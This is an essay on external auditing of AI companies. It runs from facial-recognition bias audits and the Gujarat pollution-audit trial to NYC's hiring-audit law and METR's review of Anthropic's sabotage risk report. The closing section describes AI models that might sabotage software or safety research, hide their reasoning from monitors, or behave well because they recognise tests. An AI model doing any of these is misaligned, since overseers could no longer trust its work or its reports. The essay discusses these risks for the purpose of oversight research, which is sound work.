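# Outside audits of AI companies: the proposals of Raji, Anderljung, GovAI and their colleagues

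## What an outside audit is, and the accountability gap of 2018 to 2021

In an outside audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company, people who do not work there check what the company says about its systems and how it conducts itself. Accountants do similar checks on company finances, and inspectors do them on food suppliers. AI auditing took shape in the late 2010s, when academics and journalists tested commercial software for racial and gender bias. Proposals have since expanded to cover whole companies, including how they guard their models, who decides that a model is safe to release, and how staff treat risk from day to day.

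Whether outsiders can do this well is an open question, mainly because the company knows so much more than they do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Readers of a company's published test results usually can't tell under what conditions the company ran the tests, or whether it softened or left out a bad result. Companies also use some models only internally. When a company gives outsiders more access, it does so under private contracts and can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish.

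Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because describing in detail how a model might help someone make a chemical weapon would help that person. But trusting a company to check itself is also a problem, because the firm that wants to launch a product employs the people who judge whether it is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product can ship on time.

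### Who counts as an outsider

An audit compares the performance of a product or organisation with a stated expectation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the conventional classification. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract examines them. For example, a city that buys facial recognition software might test it for bias or hire someone to do so. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the company, typically against standards that exist before the audit begins. Auditors call the company being audited the auditee.

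Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal from external oversight. Internal overseers are employed by the auditee or under contract to it, while external overseers have no such tie. In 2018, for instance, Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. This was a third-party audit by convention, but it was not external oversight by the stricter test, because Facebook had engaged the auditor.

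Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, compares two audits of hiring software that show how much the details of a contract can matter. HireVue, which sells automated assessments of video interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA, then required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the finished report. Its competitor pymetrics worked with academics, who published their contract, protocol and budget. The company paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and it could block only the release of proprietary information. Other scholars still complained of a conflict of interest. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree, and that seems right. It is more useful to know who chose the questions, who could suppress the answers and whether the auditor hoped for more work than to know which of three labels the audit carried.

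A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Brundage and colleagues count models up to a year behind the best. A frontier AI company develops such models, and a safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from such models.

Safety culture is harder to define. It means the shared habits and norms that shape how people in an organisation treat risk in practice, including those that no document records. The concept comes from the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses it by visiting sites to review documents and procedures, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Raters of AI companies have sometimes had much less evidence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company scores 75% for a strong risk culture because its framework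 mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work, which is weak evidence of what its engineers do in the week before a launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises a deeper worry, that a safety culture emerges from how people in an organisation deal with one another, so a company can't install one like a component and count on a predictable drop in risk. An auditor who checks only for a list of components may therefore fail to assess the culture itself.

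### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The early outside audits measured products rather than culture. The best known, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), needed no privileged access. It tested software that takes a photograph of a face and returns "male" or "female". Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (under the name Face++) all sold such software as an online service and offered public demonstrations, but none of them published accuracy figures on the existing tests for this task.

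Those tests would have been little help anyway, because the two researchers found that 79.6% of the people in one standard collection of faces and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. So they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they had many women in parliament and populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. They ran the portraits through the three services in April and May 2017.

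The table gives the share of faces that each service got wrong.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's service misclassified about one in three darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. The first column, which gives the kind of respectable-looking figure a company might put in a brochure, doesn't show this difference. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for at least 61% of each service's errors.

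The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have skewed the results, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held there, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained the software on too few faces like these, but they could not establish the cause because they had no way to look at the training data.

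In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the services again to see whether publicly naming the companies had made a difference. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by between 5.72 and 8.3 points. For comparison, the researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, which was about as bad as the named companies' results in 2017.

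This is good but not conclusive evidence that public embarrassment pushes companies to improve. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's services in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and two companies make a small comparison group. The follow-up also gave an example of why outsiders should do their own measuring. IBM had announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, but the outside retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the classifications to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

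A narrow test of this kind can find only the problem it looks for, a limit Bogen also stresses. Gender Shades measured one task, so it could not show how three large companies had come to sell software with such errors, who had approved it, or whether anyone inside had noticed.

### Closing the AI Accountability Gap

Those are questions about conduct, and in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) tried to answer them from inside the company. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium to which Google belongs. The gap they named has two parts. Before launch, developers struggle to foresee the harm a system may do. After launch, it can be difficult or impossible to trace harm back to its source, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

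Their case for internal auditors rested on access and timing. Outsiders could send queries to a finished model, but companies often protected training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Outsiders also tended to examine a system only after it had hurt someone. Employees could examine more of the system, and do so earlier, when they could still persuade the company to drop the product. The authors proposed judging systems against the company's own published AI principles. They conceded that critics found such principles vague, but saw no settled industry standard to use instead.

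The audit, which they called "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", has five stages. They illustrated it with two imaginary clients: a photo booth company that wants its cameras to take a picture when customers smile, and an organisation that wants software to screen for child abuse.

In the **scoping** stage, before they do much work on the software, the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles apply to it. They write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, which covers who the system might harm and how badly.

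In the **mapping** stage, the auditors record who is responsible for what, review the design's history and interview the engineers at length to learn how the team makes decisions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique for listing the foreseeable ways a design could fail. A false alarm from the child abuse tool, for example, may break up a family, and a missed case may lead to a child's death.

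During **artifact collection**, the auditors work through a checklist of documents the developers should have produced. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people, and a datasheet, which describes the training data. Often the documents are spread across several teams or don't exist. An internal auditor may be able to make the team write the missing documents, a power that outsiders rarely have.

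In **testing**, the auditors try to make the system fail by giving it inputs that target the weaknesses on their list. They produce the test results and a chart that ranks each risk by its likelihood and severity.

Finally, in **reflection**, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. They write a summary report and put everything into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone could later reconstruct the key decisions. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and go ahead, while the child abuse project might stall or end at this stage.

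The interviews come closest to examining safety culture, and they depend on engineers speaking frankly to a colleague. An outside auditor would need another way to get frank answers.

Raji and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness of internal audits is that the auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that without care the exercise can become reputation management. They saw internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks and hoped that outside auditors could use the documents, which would require the company to hand them over. They left open how much inequality in error rates a company should tolerate before it holds a product back. Because both clients were fictional, the paper offers a design for an audit but no evidence that one would change what a real company does. Two years later, Raji and other co-authors argued that internal audits were not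 enough.

### Who Audits the Auditors?

By then many people were offering AI audits, but it was unclear what they did. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini investigated this in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to the field, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and conducted ten interviews. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit, and most of the sample came from the United States, Britain and the European Union, so the percentages describe a small, mostly Western group. The researchers also used the labels more strictly than is conventional, counting contractors as second-party auditors and reserving "third-party" for people with no contract with the auditee.

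Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Just 1% of respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient, and 95% wanted the law to require audits. But they were almost evenly divided on whether the law should define what an audit is. Some feared sham audits without a legal definition, while others feared the definition would be too narrow.

Auditors mostly examined models. About 77% assessed accuracy and fairness, and as many assessed the quality of the training data. Only about half looked at the corporate environment and engineering process behind the system, and only 24% looked at whether the company protected whistleblowers. Auditors therefore most often skipped the parts of an audit that might have taught them something about safety culture.

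No first-party auditor reported lacking data or technical access, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. Each of these groups had fewer than twenty members. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made, and 65% said they lacked a commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time.

82% of respondents thought the law should require auditors to disclose at least their key results, but when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, seven supplied documentation of any kind and four supplied results. Many blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Yet every individual whom several respondents named as best in the field had published at least one audit. Respondents most often named Cathy O'Neil, the head of ORCAA, who told the researchers that she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

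## Outsider Oversight, 2022: lessons from audits in other industries

An auditor cannot insist on publishing if the client would hire someone else instead, a problem familiar to accountants, car inspectors and pollution monitors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues asked what AI auditing could learn from those fields, focusing on the United States. Raji's co-authors, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, were all at Stanford University.

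### The case against relying on internal audits

Raji had helped design an internal audit method two years earlier, and she and her three co-authors still accepted that internal audits are useful. They objected to relying on them alone, which they thought most proposed AI laws would do.

A company's internal auditors tend to look after the interests of its customers. A firm that sells software to the police will attend to what the police want, though people in the neighbourhoods they patrol may want something else. Internal auditors may also focus on what is easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of dwelling on fairness statistics and neglecting harder questions about privacy, misinformation or whether a product worked at all.

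The other reason is conflict of interest. "Outsider Oversight" cites Google, which dismissed researchers from its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that turned out to be central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

"Outsider Oversight" surveys audit systems in finance, environmental protection, transport, health care and other areas, and finds that "third-party audit" can mean anything from private testing of children's toys to public inspection of nursing homes. It argues that if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine and has to do little in response, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit".

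HireVue's audit fits that description closely. The company hired ORCAA and controlled the audit's scope. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments of job candidates and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue then announced the results through its own public relations channels. ORCAA's findings may have been right, but someone deciding whether to trust HireVue's software would have learned little more from the audit than HireVue's own staff could have told them, and nothing about the assessments ORCAA didn't review.

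The paper then examines five features of an audit system: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence, access, professional standards, and what happens after the audit.

### Targets and scope

Complaints can help an inspectorate that can't examine everyone decide whom to inspect. *Outsider Oversight* cites research by Stevenson showing that complaints about nursing homes predicted their results at later inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of bad reactions to drugs and looks more closely at products with many reports. The paper suggests a similar national system for reporting harm from AI. Regulators could use the reports to set priorities, and could offer contracts or bounties to outside auditors who investigate products that are reported repeatedly.

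However, some people are less likely to complain than others. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for instance, are less likely to report street problems to a city hotline. And someone turned down for a flat or a job may not know that an algorithm was involved. "Outsider Oversight" therefore also calls for organisations to disclose where they use such systems.

"Outsider Oversight" recommends that audits ask narrow questions. "Is there bias?" is hard to answer, but an auditor can find out whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. The paper's cautionary example is environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, which covers everything from carbon emissions to executive pay. Some companies have published detailed climate figures in their ESG reporting, while others have offered boilerplate or nothing.

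This advice is sound for testing a product but hard to apply to audits of safety culture, which is about as diffuse a subject as ESG. An auditor would have to break safety culture into smaller questions, such as whether employees who raise a concern get an answer.

### Independence

Some of the paper's strongest evidence is about independence. Enron, the American energy company, paid the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen both to audit its books and to advise it. Andersen played a part in accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion, and many people blame its fear of losing such a lucrative client. In 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies.

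Similarly, Pierce and Toffel found that private emissions-testing stations with more opportunity to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. Drivers tended not to return to stations that had failed their cars. Short and colleagues examined nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits and found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before.

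The evidence on making auditors rotate is mixed, although that last result seems to support rotation. Research on financial audits found few benefits from replacing the lead partner, although companies did issue more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a change. A new auditor also has to learn the business, and Raji and colleagues note that it might take a long time just to understand how a large platform handles the data behind its housing advertisements.

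*Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. It also recommends an audit oversight board for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to discipline auditors and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji had already proposed such a board in 2021, along with incident reporting and compulsory access to data. *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports Raji's view that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, could play a key role. The agency already had an incident database, a process for vetting outside auditors and considerable access to companies.

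### The Gujarat trial

The best experiment in this literature took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants that had to commission a pollution audit every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, take readings and report to the state regulator.

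The safeguards were good on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the readings and analyse them, so some auditors evidently weren't doing all of this work.

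The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily industrial regions. For about half of them, which the researchers picked at random, they made several changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had independent engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
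- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Where the old rules still applied, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, with 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges took their own readings at these plants, 59% were over the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors signing up.

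The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly through cleaner waste water. The fall was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment because the regulator tended to save penalties such as cutting off the electricity for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

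This trial can't show that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a common pool instead of by the auditee, although Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence of that. It also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor was paid and who checked the work, and Duflo and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effects. They have indirect evidence only about the bonuses and the checks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and at plants under the old rules, auditors seemed to report more accurately if the colleges had recently checked their work. The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone, because an auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the money and carry on as before. A central fund for AI audits might therefore achieve little unless someone also repeats part of the auditors' work.

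Some AI audits are easy to repeat. Anyone with the same photographs can run them through a facial recognition service again, as Raji and Buolamwini did. An interview about whether managers listen to bad news is much harder to repeat, and if two interviewers disagreed, it might not be clear which was wrong. The Gujarat bonuses depended on a second reading that the researchers could treat as the truth, and there is no obvious equivalent for safety culture.

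### Access

Every audit system in the survey gave auditors some way to see confidential information. AI auditors often had none, and Raji and colleagues considered this the most serious weakness in the field. Outsiders who collected data without a company's help risked legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

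Auditors who are let into a company can still miss problems if the company controls what they see. O'Rourke, who studied workplace monitoring by the accountancy firm PwC, found that its audits missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Patients at 205 English hospitals noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. Surprise visits can prevent this kind of preparation, and research on nursing homes found that they gave a better picture of the quality of care. But announced visits may be better for finding organisational problems. If so, auditors of safety culture may have to give notice, and will then need some other protection against rehearsed answers.

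"Outsider Oversight" proposes mediated access as a remedy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, tests facial recognition models through a purpose-built software interface, which lets companies keep the models confidential. Vetted auditors could have similar access to other systems, limited to what the audit requires.

NIST's record shows that an auditor with access can still fail to measure something important. Its regular tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, when it found that software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

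### Professional standards

Independent auditors with good access may still disagree. Ho found in earlier work that food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Clear rules can also help. Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors after their standards became more rule-based. But very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

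State licensing has a weaker record. Several studies found that changing the licence requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality, and tougher requirements for dentists did not improve the average patient's results. Licensing also tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body. It could cover journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics, and auditors who sold or misused a company's information could lose their accreditation. Professional standards could also help define when auditors should have legal protection.

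*Outsider Oversight* says the literature strongly supports accreditation, but Gujarat gives some reason for doubt. The regulator there could revoke auditors' certificates, yet many auditors still reported false readings. Accreditation probably does little unless someone also checks the auditors' work.

### After the audit

Raji and colleagues propose a registry of all audit reports to stop companies from hiding or misrepresenting results, as HireVue was in a position to do. Summaries would be available either to everyone or only to vetted people, and regulators might see more. Raji and colleagues accept that full publication could expose trade secrets, and they point to compromises in other industries. When the PCAOB finds certain defects at an audit firm, for example, it keeps them private if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

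The evidence on whether publishing inspection results works is mixed. Research in Berlin found that food businesses followed the rules better when the authorities had to disclose inspection results, but other researchers found similar schemes ineffective. Ho's study of restaurant grades in ten jurisdictions found that inspectors inflated grades and awarded them inconsistently, and that grading took up time they could have spent on more serious hazards. These problems are a concern for any plan to publicly grade AI companies on safety, because AI companies are much harder to inspect than restaurant kitchens.

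A single audit may not be enough. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, and it took repeated audits to reveal that the discrimination had continued.

Raji and her colleagues admit that evidence from so many fields is bound to be selective, and that they mixed audits with public inspections. They also looked at each feature separately, although some may work only in combination. Access, for instance, may matter only if the auditor is independent. This looks like a serious limitation in light of the Gujarat study, where Duflo and colleagues designed their changes to reinforce one another. The paper gives good reasons to care about all five features, but no evidence on which of them an AI audit could do without.

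### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City soon provided a partial test. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses certain software to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also publish the results and notify applicants.

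The auditor calculates impact ratios. If the software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. In American discrimination cases, a common rule of thumb is to investigate further when the ratio is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

The law only partly provides the five features. It requires an independent auditor and publication, but the employer hires the auditor, the city keeps no central registry and enforcement relies on complaints. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. This is an obstacle because most employers lease the software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's system or training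 data.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Two employers could use identical software but only one might need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives its score.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits were published in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers.

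The researchers could not tell whether the roughly 95% of employers with no public audit report were breaking the law. An employer with no report might not use such software, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

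The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. A cautious lawyer might well advise against publishing, because the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

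City officials did little to fill the gap. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the main figures. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software.

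All this supports the warning in *Outsider Oversight* that requiring audits is not enough. It also weakens the case for using complaints to choose audit targets. Applicants can complain only if they know that software was used to assess them and that the law covers it. When *Null Compliance* appeared, its researchers knew of no complaints to the agency.

But New York did not try an oversight board, a central fund or a registry, so its experience can't show whether they would have worked better. It is also unknown whether hiring has become fairer, because nobody knows how many employers use this software or what the unpublished audits found. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. It is hard to say whether its applicants are better off, since no law makes employers disclose the biases of human recruiters.

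## External scrutiny of frontier models, 2023 to 2026

It is harder to know what to test in a large language model than in hiring software, which does one job. A language model can write code, give medical advice or discuss how to grow a pathogen, and its developer may not know everything it can do. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked what outside oversight of the most capable models would require. Eight of the ten authors were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

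Earlier auditors had mostly examined products already in use. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outsiders involved much sooner, so that the outsiders' findings could affect whether a company trains a model, what safeguards it adds before release and whether it later withdraws the model. Their concerns included discrimination and disinformation, but also cyberattacks and biological weapons, where it is important to find out that a product is unsafe before anyone gets hurt.

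The audit proposals treat governance partly as a problem of information. Users, campaigners and legislators can't make good decisions about a model without knowing what it can do, whether it reliably does what people intend and how it affects the world. The developer knows most about this but may have reasons to keep quiet. For about fifty years, tobacco companies hid evidence that their products were harmful. A developer may also be unaware of a problem, because no company can test everything a general-purpose model might do. Outsiders therefore need to check the company's claims and find what it missed.

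Anderljung and colleagues call reliable information "close to a necessary condition" for good governance but far from a sufficient one. They accept that scrutiny achieves nothing unless it changes decisions, and that this may require giving regulators more power.

### The ASPIRE requirements

The paper sets out six requirements for external scrutiny: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise.

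Scrutinisers need much more access than a chat with the finished product. They should be able to test a version without safety training, which shows what the model could do if someone disabled its safeguards. They should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out hidden abilities, study older and smaller versions, and learn what data went into it. Otherwise they may approve a model whose dangerous abilities are barely hidden.

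A searching attitude guards against developers gaming the tests. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and a developer could similarly tune a model to do well on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. Benchmarks also go out of date and miss dangers that nobody thought to ask about. The paper calls for several teams to compete to break a model, with rewards for exposing flaws and legal protection for work done in good faith. It suggests that scrutinisers "might be better understood as scientists rather than auditors".

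Open-ended search departs from the advice of Raji and colleagues, who wanted auditors to ask narrow questions. A narrow question works well when there is a known hazard and a rule about it, and for frontier models there is often neither. But an open-ended search is harder to repeat or to turn into a rating, because one team may find less than another only because it is less inventive.

Proportionality means examining riskier models more closely, as aviation regulators examine new aircraft designs more closely than changes to old ones. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model is before testing it, so regulators would start from predictions based on earlier models and adjust as results came in.

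Anderljung and colleagues follow Raji and colleagues closely on independence. They argue that the developer must give up some control over who the scrutinisers are, how they are paid, what they investigate, what access they get and what happens to the results. A developer that controlled only access could still block the scrutiny.

The resources that external scrutiny needs include money, computing power and, above all, time. Rushed certification contributed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Anderljung and colleagues recommend at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) before a company deploys a frontier model, and longer as risks grow. They don't derive the figure, but they note that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had six months of evaluations before release. Waiting six months would be a large concession for a developer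 today. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and two versions in between in under a year.

Without expertise, auditors could give confident verdicts while failing to recognise dangers. No single team knows enough about everything a frontier model can do, and knowledge of biological weapons may be confined to a few government bodies.

The information ASPIRE aims to produce is mostly about models. An outsider could learn all of it and still know little about how the company's staff treat risk, although the ASPIRE paper does call for scrutinisers to check whether developers keep their public commitments.

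### Access and leaks

Every extra form of access is another way for a model to leak, and nobody can recall a copy once it is on the internet. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), soon appeared on a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this case to illustrate accidental exposure.

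Anderljung and colleagues propose structured access, in which researchers use a model through a controlled cloud interface while the company keeps the weights. Under this arrangement, Meta's researchers would have had no copy of the weights to leak.

In a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. Google supported the report, and 39 experts gave input. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and perhaps the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and full documentation.

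They then rate how much each type of access would help someone steal, copy or tamper with a model. Permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous and querying is among the least, although someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation. The proposed protections are mostly ordinary cybersecurity: work environments that don't allow exports, hardware security keys, logins that expire and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Some newer tools are less mature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

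The RUSI ratings rest on expert judgement and public incidents, many of which didn't involve evaluators, so the ratings can't show how often evaluators cause leaks. Hurel and colleagues also leave open how much access is enough, the question companies and evaluators most need to settle. The dangers they list mainly concern technical assets. The minutes of a launch meeting or an interview with an engineer would be far less useful to a thief, so security is a weaker reason to exclude auditors of safety culture.

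AI companies have described a smaller role for outsiders. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave three purposes for third-party assessment:

- confirming that the developer's own tests and reasoning are sound
- testing the model again with different methods
- supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks

The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, and that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary. Developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look. The Forum's report excludes wider auditing and checks of legal compliance, and it allows sufficiently separate employees to do some of the open-ended testing. These assessments are useful quality control, but developers keep most of the decisions that Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to give up.

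### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies how well AI models can work on their own. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that nobody should consider its early work with developers an audit of GPT-4 or Claude, because it lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to disclose what it found.

In 2025 METR got much better terms from Anthropic. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For instance, it might plant a hidden weakness in software or deliberately do poor safety research. METR assessed that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*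 (2025).

Anthropic invited METR to comment publicly. It apparently didn't pay METR, since METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it makes significant use of free access to models. The official review began on 20 August, and METR published it just under ten weeks later, on 28 October. The review was therefore shorter than six months, and it took place after the models were already on the market.

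METR saw the full report, including passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. It also saw an internal team's draft review, samples of test data and evidence about the models' abilities, and its staff could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR relied mostly on documents and answers rather than new tests, and could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training.

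METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which led to the most useful discovery. Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first said it had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this by querying the finished product.

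A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. METR understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, and Anthropic changed nothing. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions, so readers have to trust METR's account of them.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason in harmful ways without writing the reasoning down, and might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Neither point changed the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, so the conclusion may not hold for much stronger models.

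The review did well on the ASPIRE criteria of expertise and searching attitude, and fairly well on access. Ten weeks also seems proportionate for models that both organisations considered low-risk. Independence was mixed, since METR took no fee and criticised the report openly, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and the subject and decided what to share.

The review provides very little evidence about safety culture. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also asked about whistleblowing, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety framework related to sabotage. This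 could mean that there was nothing to report or that nobody wanted to report it.

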